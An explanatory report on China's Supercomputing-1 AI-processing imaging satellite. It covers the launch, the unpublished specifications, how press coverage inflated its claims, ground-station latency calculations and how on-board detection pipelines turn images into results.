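# China's Supercomputing-1 satellite and on-board AI processing of Earth images

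## The satellite, its launch and what has been published about it

Supercomputing-1 is a small Chinese Earth-observation satellite that carries a camera and a computer for running AI models on the camera's pictures. Most imaging satellites store their pictures and send them to the ground for analysis. Supercomputing-1's makers want it to analyse pictures in orbit and send down only the results, which they say will cut the wait for information from hours to minutes. S·AIDC, a computing company in Beijing, led the development and plans a fleet of about a thousand such satellites.

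Supercomputing-1 was launched at 12:03 Beijing time on 20 September 2026 from the Dongfeng Commercial Space Innovation Test Zone, at the Jiuquan Satellite Launch Center in north-west China. The rocket, a Kinetica-1 with the serial number Y18, put nine satellites into orbit. CAS Space, a commercial firm incubated by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, makes and operates the rocket. Nearly everything the press has reported about Supercomputing-1 originally came from CAS Space or S·AIDC.

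*力箭一号“一箭9星”发射成功*, a Science and Technology Daily report by 付 (2026), gives the fullest list of the satellites on the rocket. Besides Supercomputing-1, the rocket carried three Diting satellites for monitoring radio signals, the communications and computing test satellite Pengcheng Nanke-1, two Qinling satellites from Northwestern Polytechnical University, and one satellite each from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Mechanics and the Shanghai Institute of Satellite Engineering. Headlines focused on Supercomputing-1, partly because S·AIDC had bought the right to name the rocket.

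Kinetica-1 is a four-stage solid-fuel rocket that often carries several customers' satellites at once, according to China in Space's *Handful of CGSTL-Built Satellites Delivered by CAS Space* (2026). In 南方日报's *力箭一号遥十八“一箭9星”发射成功 “广东造”火箭把卫星装进“标准货架”* (2026), Sun Liangjie, one of the rocket's deputy chief designers, explained how nine satellites fit on one rocket. CAS Space uses standard brackets and common electrical connections so that its engineers don't have to redesign the rocket for each load. He said the most critical part is timing the releases so that no satellite disturbs the next.

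### Some basic terms

Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. A satellite at 500 km, a common height for cameras, moves at about 7.6 km a second and circles the planet in roughly 95 minutes. Imaging satellites usually fly in a sun-synchronous orbit, a low orbit that passes close to the poles. Its plane turns by just under one degree a day to match the Earth's travel round the sun, so the satellite passes over a given latitude at about the same solar time every day. Shadows fall similarly from one picture to the next, which makes it easier to tell a real change on the ground from a change in the light.

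Earth observation, or remote sensing, means measuring the planet's surface and atmosphere from above. The product can be a picture, but many users need information extracted from it. A flood agency, for example, wants to know which roads are under water.

An AI model can extract that kind of answer. Engineers first train the model by adjusting its internal numbers over a very large set of examples, which takes a great deal of computing. The finished model then processes new images one at a time, a step called inference that takes a tiny fraction of the computing. Today, "AI on a satellite" nearly always means inference. The Chengdu company ADA Space does plan to train models in orbit, but on only 400 of its 2,800 planned computing satellites, according to Xinhua's *From ground to orbit* (2026).

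Engineers usually rate the chips for this work in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. This is a peak figure, normally for low-precision arithmetic, and a working model gets less. Qianjiang Evening News' *之江实验室研发的卫星“超强大脑”* (2024) describes a satellite computer from the Chinese research institute Zhejiang Lab that is about as big as a portable hard drive, weighs under a kilogram and reaches 32 TOPS. Larger satellite computers have since reached several hundred TOPS.

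### The camera and the computer

The launch reports describe two payloads. One is what 付 calls a “4米可见光相机”, a 4-metre visible-light camera, and the other is an AI computer.

Four metres must be the ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The industry routinely describes cameras this way. SmallSat News (2025), for instance, lists a "5-meter resolution camera" on another small Chinese satellite, Yuxing-3 08. The figure is too large to be the width of a lens or mirror. The main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope is 2.4 metres across, and the body of the Kinetica-1 rocket, which also had to carry eight other satellites, is only 2.65 metres across.

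The optics support the same conclusion. The finest detail that a telescope can separate is about 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ aperture, where the aperture is the width of the lens or mirror. In green light, with a wavelength of 0.55 micrometres, a 4-metre mirror at a height of 500 km would separate details about 8 cm apart, which is comparable to the largest spy satellites. Separating details 4 metres apart would need an aperture of only about 8 cm. A designer would probably make it somewhat wider to collect more light, but the camera would still fit easily on a small satellite.

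付 also calls Supercomputing-1 a high-resolution satellite, which overstates its 4-metre resolution. Eight Jilin imaging satellites launched on the same type of rocket in April 2026 have a resolution of about half a metre, and they also process images on board with some help from AI, according to China in Space's *CGSTL Deploys Eight Imaging Satellite With Non-Earth Target Capabilites*. One Supercomputing-1 pixel covers the same area as about 64 of theirs, so its camera is not an advance.

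Much less has been published about the computer. CAS Space says only that it processes data in orbit and recognises targets. The intended uses are smart cities, surveying and policing natural resources, precision farming, environmental protection and disaster relief. Almost any operator of an imaging satellite could list the same uses, and no report names a customer who has agreed to pay for any of them.

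### What nobody has published

Much about the satellite is unpublished, even about the computer that is its selling point. Neither S·AIDC nor CAS Space has named the processor or given its speed in TOPS. Nobody has said how much electrical power the computer draws, which AI models are on board or what objects they can recognise. The width of the strip the camera photographs, the speed of the downlink (the connection that carries data to the ground) and the number of ground stations are also unpublished. Without these figures, an outsider can't work out how many images the satellite could process in a day or how quickly a result could reach anyone.

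The launch coverage includes one computing figure, but it is for other satellites. *"超智算一号"卫星成功发射 天数天算工程化落地迈出关键一步* (证券时报, from the Shanghai Securities News) gives a peak of 744 TOPS for each satellite in the Three-Body constellation, an earlier Chinese project. Applying that figure to Supercomputing-1 would be a guess.

The satellite's mass is also unpublished, though the rocket's capacity sets a loose limit. Kinetica-1 can lift 1,500 kg to a sun-synchronous orbit at 500 km. If this flight went to about that height, its nine satellites weighed at most 167 kg each on average, less their share of the brackets' weight. CAS Space says its Kinetica rockets have carried 121 satellites and one spacecraft with a combined mass of a little over 21 tonnes, or roughly 170 kg each. But satellites that share a launch can differ widely in mass, so Supercomputing-1 could weigh 30 kg or 300 kg and still be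 consistent with both averages.

The announcements describe the orbit only as "planned", and its height remains unknown. Every earlier Kinetica-1 flight aimed for a sun-synchronous orbit, so this one very probably did too. The rocket launched at 12:03 Beijing time, which was about 10:45 a.m. by local solar time because clocks at Jiuquan run more than an hour ahead of the sun. If it flew straight into a sun-synchronous orbit, the launch time implies that its satellites cross the sunlit side of the Earth at mid-morning, a common choice for cameras.

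There is also no sign, as of early December 2026, that S·AIDC has released an image from the satellite or the result of a test. Coverage seems to have stopped within about a week of the launch. It is debatable whether eleven weeks without results is significant. ADA Space announced results from an AI satellite less than two weeks after its launch in September 2024 (China Daily, 2024), so a quick demonstration is possible. However, *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (EHangzhou, 2026) describes results from the Three-Body satellites that came after nearly nine months of testing. Supercomputing-1 may be working well, but the public evidence so far shows only that it reached orbit, and the published claims about its performance describe what it is intended to do.

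### The company and its constellation

S·AIDC's full name is 超智算（北京）科技有限公司, roughly "Super AI Computing (Beijing) Technology". Yicai's *China’s CAS Space Sends AI Computing Power Satellite Into Space* (2026) calls it a "computing power provider", the usual Chinese business term for a firm that supplies processing capacity to others. The launch coverage does not cover when it was founded, who owns it, what it earns or whether it runs data centres on the ground.

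It is unclear who built the satellite. 付 writes that S·AIDC led its "customised" development (主导定制研发), but uses the standard term for a prime contractor (抓总研制) for the Diting satellites in the same article. The difference may be accidental, but it would also fit a computing company ordering a satellite to its own specification from an unnamed manufacturer.

The company presented the project in early June 2026 at an event in Shijingshan, a district of western Beijing that is trying to attract space and AI businesses. 孙 (2026) reports in *“超智算一号”算力卫星在京首发* that S·AIDC also signed up two groups of members for an industry alliance there. The technical members, including CAS Space's Beijing company and the Shanghai Aerospace Electronic Technology Institute, are to work on satellite computers, networking between satellites and coordination with the ground. The other members, including Tsinghua University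 and the Beijing firm Aotian Technology, are to find uses for the results.

CAS Space is S·AIDC's partner in the venture as well as its launch provider, so it is not an independent authority when the press cites it on what the satellite can do.

Supercomputing-1 is supposed to be the start of what S·AIDC calls its AI computing constellation. The planned size is usually given as about a thousand satellites in low orbit, a figure that appears in 快科技's *一箭9星！中科宇航力箭一号遥十八发射成功 超智算一号开启“天感天算”* (2026) without a date or a budget. 证券时报 reports that the company's next step is to expand its capacity in orbit, also without a schedule. 钛媒体's *“超智算一号”成功入轨，太空算力网络点亮首个在轨核心节点* calls the satellite the first core node of a distributed computing network in space, but the other 999 or so satellites are still only planned.

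### How the story changed in retelling

The English name "Supercomputing-1" is a mistranslation of 超智算一号, or at least a loose one. In Chinese, 超算 is short for supercomputing, while 智算, literally "intelligent computing", means computing for AI. According to a state television explanation reprinted in IT之家's *“能装一个宇宙”* (2026), supercomputing starts from physical laws and works out step by step what will happen, while AI computing finds patterns in data. The satellite's name puts the character for "super" in front of 智算, so "Super AI Computing-1" would be closer. "Supercomputing-1" drops the AI and suggests a supercomputer in orbit, which nothing the company has published supports.

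In June, 孙 described the satellite as part of the country's first integrated "首箭首星" project, a slogan that means something like "first rocket, first satellite". It referred to a sponsorship deal in which a computing company took exclusive naming rights to a rocket, apparently for the first time in China, and the same rocket would carry the company's first satellite. The rocket, Kinetica-1, had already flown fifteen times. 快科技 adds that the name 超智算号 was painted on its side. The June report also credits the project with putting AI computing on both the rocket and the satellite, though nobody has explained what the AI on the rocket was for.

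Chinese reports on launch day disagreed about whether the satellite was a first for China or for S·AIDC. 钛媒体 described it as S·AIDC's first project of the kind. 华尔街见闻's *国内首个 “首箭首星” 一体化算力卫星 “超智算一号” 成功发射* calls it a national first in the headline and a company first in the text.

Publications in other languages then covered the story. Tom's Hardware's *China puts AI compute into orbit with Supercomputing-1 satellite*, which drew on a report in the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes, called it China's first integrated "rocket and satellite" AI computing project. That is roughly the original claim, but a reader who doesn't know about the naming rights will probably take it for an engineering achievement. TecnoAndroid's *Supercomputing-1, la Cina porta l’AI in orbita con CAS Space*, written in Italian, made the broader claim that China had put an AI computing system into orbit for the first time.

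AI computing in orbit predates Supercomputing-1 by about two years at least. China Daily reported in 2024 that an ADA Space satellite had run 13 tests of a large AI model in orbit. The twelve Three-Body satellites have been in orbit since May 2025 and carry ten AI models, according to EHangzhou. *China Launches Three Test Satellites for Space-Based AI Computing* (Hu and Song, 2026) reports that another Kinetica-1 rocket carried three test satellites for AI computing only two months before Supercomputing-1. 证券时报 cites industry analysts who say Supercomputing-1 takes computing in space beyond papers and experiments, even though the same article describes the Three-Body satellites already in orbit.

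A third change concerns hardware. 快科技 writes that Supercomputing-1 combines its on-board computer with laser links to other satellites. In June, however, according to 孙, S·AIDC's chief technology officer, Li Peiyang, attributed the laser links to the planned constellation, and networking between satellites was among the problems the new alliance still had to work on. CAS Space's descriptions mention a camera and a computer but no laser terminal. A lone satellite would also have no others in its constellation to link to. S·AIDC may have fitted a terminal for later use, but on present evidence it is more likely that a feature of the planned constellation was included by mistake in the description of its first satellite.

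### The "hours to minutes" claim

The same slip affects the central promise of faster data response. According to 孙, Li said in June that the constellation would use laser links to build a fast network between satellites and cut data response time from several hours to 分钟级, "the level of minutes". By September, the claim was about the single satellite and no longer mentioned the constellation or lasers. 南方日报 and 华尔街见闻 say in almost identical wording, presumably from one press release, that the satellite can interpret images and identify targets in space and send down only the high-value results, cutting response time from the traditional several hours to the level of minutes. Yicai makes the same claim in English and attributes it to CAS Space.

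That is a much stronger claim than the one Li made. In a linked fleet, a satellite that finds a fire can send a message through other satellites until it reaches one with a ground station in view. A satellite on its own has to wait until it flies over a ground station, unless it can use someone else's relay, and nobody has said that Supercomputing-1 can.

None of these reports defines when the response time starts or ends, either. It could start when a customer requests an image or when the camera takes it, and end when the computer finishes or when the customer receives the answer. "Level of minutes" could mean three minutes or fifty. The reports also don't name the system that takes "several hours", so the baseline can't be checked. 证券时报 limits the promise to "cross-regional" (跨域) response time but doesn't explain the term.

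Tom's Hardware kept "cross-regional" but changed response time to processing time, and TecnoAndroid did the same. This changes what the satellite has to achieve. Response time runs from taking the image to a user having something usable, and processing is one step in that chain. A faster computer in orbit can save hours only if those hours were being spent on processing or on moving the raw images.

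## Where the hours go when images are processed on the ground

Suppose a forestry agency needs to know how far a wildfire has spread. It orders a picture from a satellite operator, whose planners schedule the new target among the others and write a command for the satellite. The command is sent through a ground station, an antenna site that exchanges signals with satellites, so it may have to wait until the satellite comes into range. The satellite then has to reach a point in its orbit where it can photograph the fire. It takes the picture in seconds at most and stores it in memory.

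The image stays on board until the satellite passes a ground station with a free antenna. The station receives the raw data and sends them to a data centre, where software corrects the brightness of the pixels, removes distortions and lines the picture up with a map. An analyst or an AI model picks out the burning area, and the operator sends the agency a picture, a map or an alert.

S·AIDC's promise is about response time, which only starts when the camera takes the image. With processing on the ground, it is a sum:

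response time = wait for a pass + downlink + ground processing + delivery

A pass is the few minutes in which a satellite is in view of a given station. Zhao, Cen and Zhu (2025), in *The Space above the Sky*, split the same route slightly differently, into the wait in orbit, the radio signal's travel time, the transmission to the station, the onward transmission to a data centre and the computing. They leave out the travel time, which is only a few milliseconds, and stop counting when the data centre finishes, so their totals exclude delivery.

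Response time is the sum of several delays, and a faster computer would shorten only the processing. If a picture waits 90 minutes for a pass, spends 10 minutes in processing and needs one more minute for everything else, the response time is 101 minutes. Instantaneous processing would reduce it to 91 minutes.

### The wait before the picture

The total starts when the image is taken, so it leaves out the wait for a satellite to come into position, which may be the agency's longest. *Revisiting-Aware In-Orbit Edge Computing for Earth Observation* (Sun, Ni and colleagues, 2026) explains that how often a satellite can photograph a place depends on its orbit, the width of the strip its camera covers and how far it can tilt to the side. NASA's Terra and Aqua satellites carry a very wide-angle instrument and cover the whole planet every one or two days. Europe's Sentinel-2 cameras record more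 detail but cover a strip only 290 km wide, and two of the satellites working together revisit a place every five days, according to eoPortal, an online satellite directory.

Suppose Supercomputing-1 photographs a strip 20 km wide and can only look straight down. Covering the equator would take about 2,000 such strips, and the satellite crosses the equator's sunlit side about 15 times a day, so it would need more than four months. If the satellite can tilt 30 degrees to either side, it can reach a band about 600 km wide, and it passes within range of a place at Beijing's latitude every three or four days on average. Clouds lengthen the wait. *Resource-efficient In-orbit Detection of Earth Objects* (2024) cites statistics in which clouds obscured 67% of satellite observations.

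On-board computing can't shorten this wait, because the computer has nothing to analyse until the camera has taken the picture. More satellites or a better choice of orbit can shorten it. Huxiu's *最近上天的卫星，为什么越来越“聪明”了？* (2026) describes two radar satellites, launched three days before Supercomputing-1, that fly in an orbit tilted at 55 degrees to the equator instead of a near-polar one. They don't pass over the poles, but they spend more time over the middle and low latitudes, where the interval between comparable radar images falls from several days to one day. S·AIDC's planned thousand satellites would also bring a camera over each place much more often.

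### The wait for a ground station

A satellite can transmit to a ground station only when it is above the station's horizon. The angle between the station and a satellite on its horizon, measured at the centre of the Earth, is θ, where cos θ = R ÷ (R + h), R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and h is the satellite's height. At 500 km, θ is about 22 degrees, so a satellite that passes directly overhead is in view for about 44 of the 360 degrees of its orbit. At 95 minutes per orbit, that is just under 12 minutes.

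Real contacts are shorter because hills and buildings block the lowest part of the sky. If a station only works when the satellite is more than 5 degrees above the horizon, the longest pass lasts about 9 minutes, and most are shorter because the satellite passes to one side of the station. *Enabling Near-realtime Remote Sensing via Satellite-Ground Collaboration of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usable time at about 5 minutes per pass. Zhao Kuibo, deputy general manager of the firm Jiusheng Satellite, said in China Securities Journal's *从“天数地算”到“天数天算”* (2025) that low-orbit satellites typically get four to eight contacts a day, each lasting 5 to 10 minutes.

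Those contacts fall into two groups a day. The Earth turns almost 24 degrees during one orbit, so at Beijing's latitude each new track lies about 2,000 km west of the last. A station near Beijing could contact a sun-synchronous satellite on about two consecutive orbits in the morning, then not again until the evening, when the Earth's rotation had carried the station round to the other side of the orbit. A second station at Kashgar, in the far west of China, would extend each group to about four orbits. Two gaps of roughly seven to nine hours would remain every day, and more stations inside the country could only shorten them slightly.

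How long a picture waits depends on where the satellite takes it, and not simply on how far away that is. Take a satellite at 500 km with stations only at Beijing and Kashgar:

- It photographs Brasília while heading south, goes round the far side of the planet and comes up over Beijing about 50 minutes later.
- It photographs Nairobi, which is much closer to China, just after its morning group of passes has ended. It comes back into range about five and a half hours later.
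- When it photographs Henan province, it is already in view of Beijing. If it can transmit during the same pass, the picture hardly waits at all.

These calculations are for an assumed orbit and assumed stations, but they explain why a delay of hours is realistic for some targets and not for others. The oceans are a good example. Wu Yirong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said in The Straits Times' *China eyes supercomputing capabilities in space* that satellites often can't promptly send down data collected over them. Polar stations and relay satellites can shorten the gaps.

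Satellites in a large fleet also compete for antennas. Zhao and colleagues simulated one day of operation for 153 imaging satellites at 475 km, each collecting about a terabyte. With one provider's ground stations, the average time from capture to the end of processing was 395.6 minutes. It fell to 20.7 minutes with 48 stations pooled from several providers and a scheduling method that assigned satellites to antennas. Both cases assumed the same range of processing speeds, so nearly all of the six-hour difference came from waiting in orbit.

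A single small satellite wouldn't have to wait behind 152 others from its own fleet, but cost could still delay its downloads. Zhao and colleagues report that renting an antenna costs about $22 a minute and that operators sometimes skip passes to save money.

### How much there is to send

Once the satellite is in view, the downlink time is almost entirely the number of bits divided by the bit rate. *Scheduling Agile Earth Observation Satellites with Onboard Processing and Real-Time Monitoring* (2025) also includes the signal's travel time, the distance divided by the speed of light, but this is less than a hundredth of a second even for a satellite 2,000 km away.

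The size and transmission time of one picture can be estimated from the 4-metre resolution given in the launch reports, assuming that Supercomputing-1 photographs a square 20 km on each side, records three colours at 12 bits each, doesn't compress the result and transmits at 300 megabits per second.

- The picture has 5,000 × 5,000 pixels, or 25 million.
- Each pixel takes 3 × 12 = 36 bits, so the picture is 0.9 gigabits, or about 110 megabytes.
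- Sending it takes 3 seconds.

The assumed rate is modest. The European Space Agency lists a downlink rate of 560 megabits per second for its Sentinel-2 satellites, and those in Zhao and colleagues' simulation peak at 1.6 gigabits per second. Even at 100 megabits per second, a 6-minute contact would carry 40 of these pictures.

For one picture from this camera, the wait for a ground station matters far more than bandwidth. Sending a short text alert instead of the picture would save about three seconds of transmission, while missing a pass adds at least an hour and a half to the wait if there is only one station.

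Bandwidth starts to matter when the camera runs continuously. The ground track moves at about 7.1 km a second, so ten minutes of imaging produces a strip more than 4,200 km long, equal to about 212 of the square pictures. The strip contains 191 gigabits of data and takes about ten and a half minutes to send, roughly one whole pass. The camera would fill the memory about as fast as the radio could empty it, but the camera could run for much of the day, while the radio can transmit for only a few minutes at a time.

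Sharper cameras reach the limit much sooner. At half a metre, the same square has 64 times as many pixels and takes a little over three minutes to send. A camera with that resolution and the same 20 km strip would collect as much data in about ten seconds as the satellite can send in a full pass. Operators of such satellites use faster radios, but transmission capacity is still short. In Sun and colleagues' simulation, a conventional system with ten ground stations delivered only about 30% of the data collected within a 24-hour window. The rest had to wait, so users effectively received images of those places less often than the satellite took them.

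The case for on-board processing is often based on satellites that produce very large amounts of data. The Hangzhou government's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026) quotes an estimate that one remote-sensing satellite can generate about 0.1 petabytes a day. At 300 megabits per second, sending one day's data would take a month of uninterrupted transmission. The estimate is a hundred times what Zhao and colleagues assume for each of their satellites, so it can't be typical. A satellite that did produce so much would have to discard most of it or find the useful part in orbit. The argument is much weaker for Supercomputing-1, whose camera has a resolution of 4 metres.

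### Processing on the ground

Processing time on the ground depends largely on what the user wants. NASA's *Data Latency* describes a scale of processing levels that starts at Level 0, the raw instrument data. Level 1 adds times, locations and calibration, and Level 2 converts the data into physical measurements. Level 3 puts the measurements on a regular grid, and Level 4 is the output of models. An agency fighting a fire can use fairly low-level data, while a climate scientist comparing decades of measurements needs a consistent record.

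NASA's standard products usually take between 8 and 40 hours, and some higher-level ones take up to two months. Much of that time is spent waiting for better inputs, a delay that faster computers wouldn't remove. Placing each pixel on a map requires the satellite's exact position. Standard products use the definitive orbit, which may not be available until later, while quick products use a predicted one. Some quick products also use less accurate supporting data from other sources.

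The computing itself can be quick. Zhao and colleagues assume that correcting an image and fitting it to a map takes 6 to 12 minutes per gigabyte. At that rate, the 110-megabyte picture would take about a minute.

### What existing services achieve

Published response times range from under a minute to about four hours, partly because operators measure different things. NASA's *Wildfire Detection in the US and Canada Within a Minute* describes the fastest version of FIRMS, the agency's fire-mapping service. Copernicus, the European Union's Earth-observation programme, publishes averages for its Sentinel satellites. SpaceNews' *Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes* reports figures from the American company Vantor. Two other companies publish their own figures, BlackSky in *Gen-3* and Planet in its documentation.

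| Service | Time | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| FIRMS, worldwide | Within 3 hours | Observation to published fire location |
| FIRMS, parts of the US with a station in view | Under 60 seconds | Observation to fire detection |
| FIRMS, Honolulu and Monterey stations | 20–30 minutes | The same, but with data sent on after the pass ends |
| Sentinel-1 radar, fast products | 1 hour 26 minutes | Average from acquisition to publication, late 2024 |
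| Sentinel-2 cameras | 3 hours 57 minutes | Average from acquisition to publication, late 2024 |
| Vantor | 11–15 minutes | Image capture to delivery, for one unnamed customer |
| BlackSky | As little as 60 minutes | Collection to delivered intelligence; a promise based on 16 satellites |
| Planet's SkySat | Typically 2 hours | Capture to a first black-and-white image, not yet fitted to a map |

The Copernicus, Vantor and Planet figures cover only the time until an image is available. Someone still has to find the flooded road or burning hillside in it, so the full response time is longer. FIRMS delivers the fire's location, so its figures are the closest match to what S·AIDC is promising.

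Sentinel-2's four hours may not be the fastest the ground route could manage, so they only weakly support the claim that the traditional route takes "several hours". ESA uses every available ground station to speed up delivery, but it only aims to publish Sentinel-2 images within 24 hours and has no faster version of them. In September 2024, the average rose to 14.2 hours, which Copernicus attributed to publication delays at the source of the data. That was an administrative or technical problem on the ground, and the satellites were still passing their stations as usual.

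Vantor's government customers were asking for delivery in 60 to 90 minutes two years before the SpaceNews article, and some now want it in less than 10. Vantor cut its delivery time by processing the images in the antenna provider's cloud instead of first moving the raw data elsewhere. Vantor (2026) says that moving the downlink site by 500 miles can also change delivery time by more than 20 minutes. A satellite covers that distance in about two minutes, so the rest of the difference presumably comes from missing one station and waiting for another.

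The fastest FIRMS service is the best evidence that ground processing can be fast. Its satellites broadcast while they observe, antennas in Wisconsin, Virginia and Puerto Rico relay the signal as it arrives, and computers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison merge the streams. In June 2022, a satellite detected a fire at 12:17 and it was on the map by 12:19. The job is easier than processing images from a 4-metre camera because these instruments produce far coarser pictures. The service is also this fast only where the satellite is in view of an antenna, and elsewhere FIRMS users may wait up to three hours for the same kind of detection.

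Chinese coverage tends to compare on-board processing with slow ground processing. Science and Technology Daily's *AI上天，卫星数据“地算”变“天算”* (2026) says that a wildfire image often takes days to reach the commander through a ground station and a data centre. Some Chinese services may well take that long, but the faster ones abroad don't. If Supercomputing-1 photographed a fire in Henan while in view of a Beijing station, an ordinary data centre could probably produce a result within minutes. A result for a fire near Nairobi would take hours, but most of that time would pass before the satellite came within range of a ground station. A result computed on board would be delayed just as long unless it could reach the ground another way.

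## How the on-board computer turns an image into a result

S·AIDC has not published how Supercomputing-1 processes its images. The fullest description, in the Shanghai Securities News, lists three tasks: interpreting images, filtering data and "intelligent judgement" (智能研判). Engineers of other small satellites have explained their methods in far more detail. The steps vary little between satellites, so Supercomputing-1 probably uses a similar method.

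CogniSAT-6, a small satellite that runs AI software from the company Ubotica, is a close match. Each pixel in its images covers 5 metres on the ground, according to Zilberstein (2024) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain*, Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues (2026) used the satellite to find ships near busy ports and identify which had moved between images.

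### What a 4-metre pixel can show

The camera limits what any software can find. These are typical sizes for some possible targets:

| Object | Assumed size | Size in 4-metre pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 4.5 × 1.8 m | 1 × 0.5 |
| Articulated lorry | 16 × 2.5 m | 4 × 0.6 |
| Two-lane road | 7 m wide | about 2 wide |
| Small fishing boat | 20 × 6 m | 5 × 1.5 |
| Mid-sized airliner | 38 × 36 m | 9 × 9 |
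| Cargo ship | 200 × 32 m | 50 × 8 |
| Burn scar of 3 hectares | 173 × 173 m | 43 × 43 |

A car fills about half the area of one pixel, so its colour blends with the road's. Software might detect that a car park is fuller than last week, but it couldn't count the cars. The cargo ship covers about 400 pixels, enough to measure its length and orientation.

Supercomputing-1 probably cannot identify smaller boats reliably. When Castro Traba and colleagues matched ships between images, they ignored any shorter than 60 metres, or 12 of CogniSAT-6's pixels. Twelve of Supercomputing-1's pixels would cover 48 metres, which is longer than most fishing boats. A smaller boat may still appear as a bright dot on dark water, but a breaking wave can look the same.

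Floods and burn scars are easier to detect because they are large. *Assessing the Added Value of Onboard Earth Observation Processing* (Thind, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian service that aims to map burn scars as small as 3 hectares from pixels of about 3 metres. A European service already maps scars of roughly 10 hectares or more from 20-metre pixels, so the smallest cover about 250 pixels. With a camera that has 4-metre pixels, a 3-hectare scar would cover nearly 1,900.

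The range of colours the camera records is a bigger doubt than its resolution. Mapping software often relies on near-infrared light, because healthy plants reflect it strongly while water and burnt ground reflect much less. Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025), in *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, mapped floods using three visible colours plus near-infrared. If Supercomputing-1's visible-light camera records no near-infrared, its software will be less able to distinguish a burn scar from dark soil, or muddy floodwater from a muddy field.

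### Correcting the image and placing it on a map

The detector in the camera produces a raw number for each pixel. Its elements differ slightly in sensitivity, and each gives a small reading even in darkness, so the software corrects them one by one:

corrected value = (raw value − dark reading) ÷ sensitivity

After this correction, equally bright patches of ground have equal pixel values. If the calibration is out of date, stripes remain, and a model can mistake them for real edges. The correction leaves blur and random noise in the image, and removing them takes more computing.

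Correcting raw images before running a detector may not be worth the trouble. In *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026), researchers added different amounts of blur and noise to sharp satellite pictures and trained three small ship detectors on each version. Moderate blur or noise made little difference, but severe blur and noise together made detection much worse. Doubling the pixel size from 1 to 2 metres usually lowered a standard detection score by 4 to 8 percentage points. However, each detector was tested on pictures degraded in the same way as those it was trained on. A detector trained on clean pictures could do much worse on raw ones.

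The next step is to work out where the pixels are on the map. The inputs are the time, the satellite's position and the direction in which the camera was pointing. From these, the software traces a line from a pixel to the ground and calculates a latitude and longitude. Small errors in the inputs become large ones on the ground. For a satellite at 500 km looking straight down:

- A pointing error of a hundredth of a degree moves everything by about 87 metres, or 22 pixels.
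- A clock error of a hundredth of a second moves it by about 71 metres.

Hills add another error when the camera is tilted. At 30 degrees from vertical, the top of a 1,000-metre mountain appears almost 600 metres from its true position unless the software corrects for this with a height map.

A location error of 87 metres hardly matters to a patrol boat looking for a ship, but it could place a flood on the wrong road on a map. Ground processing can correct the error by aligning the picture with an accurate reference image. A satellite can do the same if it stores the reference images and uses computing time to align the picture.

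CogniSAT-6 saves computation by running its ship model on the raw image. Before the satellite takes the picture, engineers calculate how pixels correspond to map positions and send up the coefficients. The satellite then only has to convert the positions of the ships it finds, perhaps a few dozen points instead of millions of pixels. This method depends on the camera pointing where the engineers expected. For one pair of pictures of Port Said in Egypt, the positions were so far off that the software miscalculated the overlap between the pictures and matched no ships correctly. The results recovered when the engineers removed the overlap check.

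### Tiles and clouds

A neural network, the kind of AI model that does most of this work, usually takes images of a fixed, fairly small size. Shrinking a whole 5,000 × 5,000 pixel scene to 500 × 500 would reduce the cargo ship to a smudge 5 pixels long. The software therefore cuts the scene into full-resolution tiles, 100 of them if each is 500 × 500 pixels.

A ship on the boundary between two tiles would be split, and the model might not recognise either part. If the tiles overlap by 50 pixels, any ship up to 200 metres long appears whole in at least one of them, but the number of tiles rises to 121.

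The best tile size depends on the computer. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (Delgado-Rosa, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for spotting aircraft. Raising the model's input from 640 to 1,024 pixels a side improved its detection of small aircraft but cut its speed on a test machine from 48 images a second to 34.

Next, a small model estimates how cloudy each tile is, and the software drops the cloudiest ones to save processing time. Du and colleagues, for example, counted a tile as cloudy if clouds covered more than 70% of it. Dropping a clear tile is worse than keeping a cloudy one, because the satellite may then delete the only picture of a fire. Du and colleagues therefore weighted that mistake twice as heavily when they trained their model.

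Cloud-detection models can also fail badly on a new camera. Du and colleagues trained theirs on images from Sentinel-2 and tested it on images from Kanyini, a small Australian satellite with much coarser pixels. It classified only 40% of the tiles correctly, which is worse than random guessing. After they retrained the last part of the model on Kanyini's own images, it classified 97% correctly. Their flood model, however, did slightly better on Kanyini's images than on the kind it was trained on, so it is hard to predict which models will work on a different camera.

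### Finding the objects and reporting them

The main model processes the remaining tiles. Its early layers detect simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. A detection model outputs a box around each object it finds, with a class such as "ship" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A segmentation model labels every pixel, which suits floods and burn scars because they have no standard shape.

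CogniSAT-6 also uses segmentation for ships. Its software groups the labelled pixels into separate vessels and measures the length, width and direction of each. Two ships moored side by side can merge into one wide object at this stage.

The operator has to choose how confident the model must be before the software reports a detection. Lowering this threshold produces more false alarms from rocks, piers and waves, while raising it causes the software to miss more real ships. The model can also only assign the classes it was trained on, so it may label an offshore wind turbine as a ship if it has no class for turbines.

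Because the tiles overlap, the model can find the same ship twice. The software converts all the boxes to positions in the full scene and compares each pair:

overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one of them

If two boxes overlap by more than a set limit, often 50%, the software keeps the box with the higher confidence and deletes the other. Suppose two boxes of 50 × 8 pixels surround the same ship but are offset by 5 pixels along its length. They share 360 of the 440 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 82%, so the software deletes the one with the lower confidence.

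The same rule can delete a real ship. If two 200-metre ships lie side by side at 45 degrees to the image's edges, an upright box around either one measures about 41 × 41 pixels. The boxes overlap by about 59%, and the software discards one ship as a duplicate. Boxes that rotate with the ship avoid this but require a more complicated model.

Finally, the computer packages the result. A typical record contains the object's coordinates and class, the time and the model's confidence, and takes up perhaps a hundred bytes. Adding a small image clip lets a person check the finding. A clip of 100 × 100 pixels, in three colours at 12 bits each, is 45 kilobytes before compression. Records and clips for twenty ships would total about 0.9 megabytes, less than 1% of the size of the full scene.

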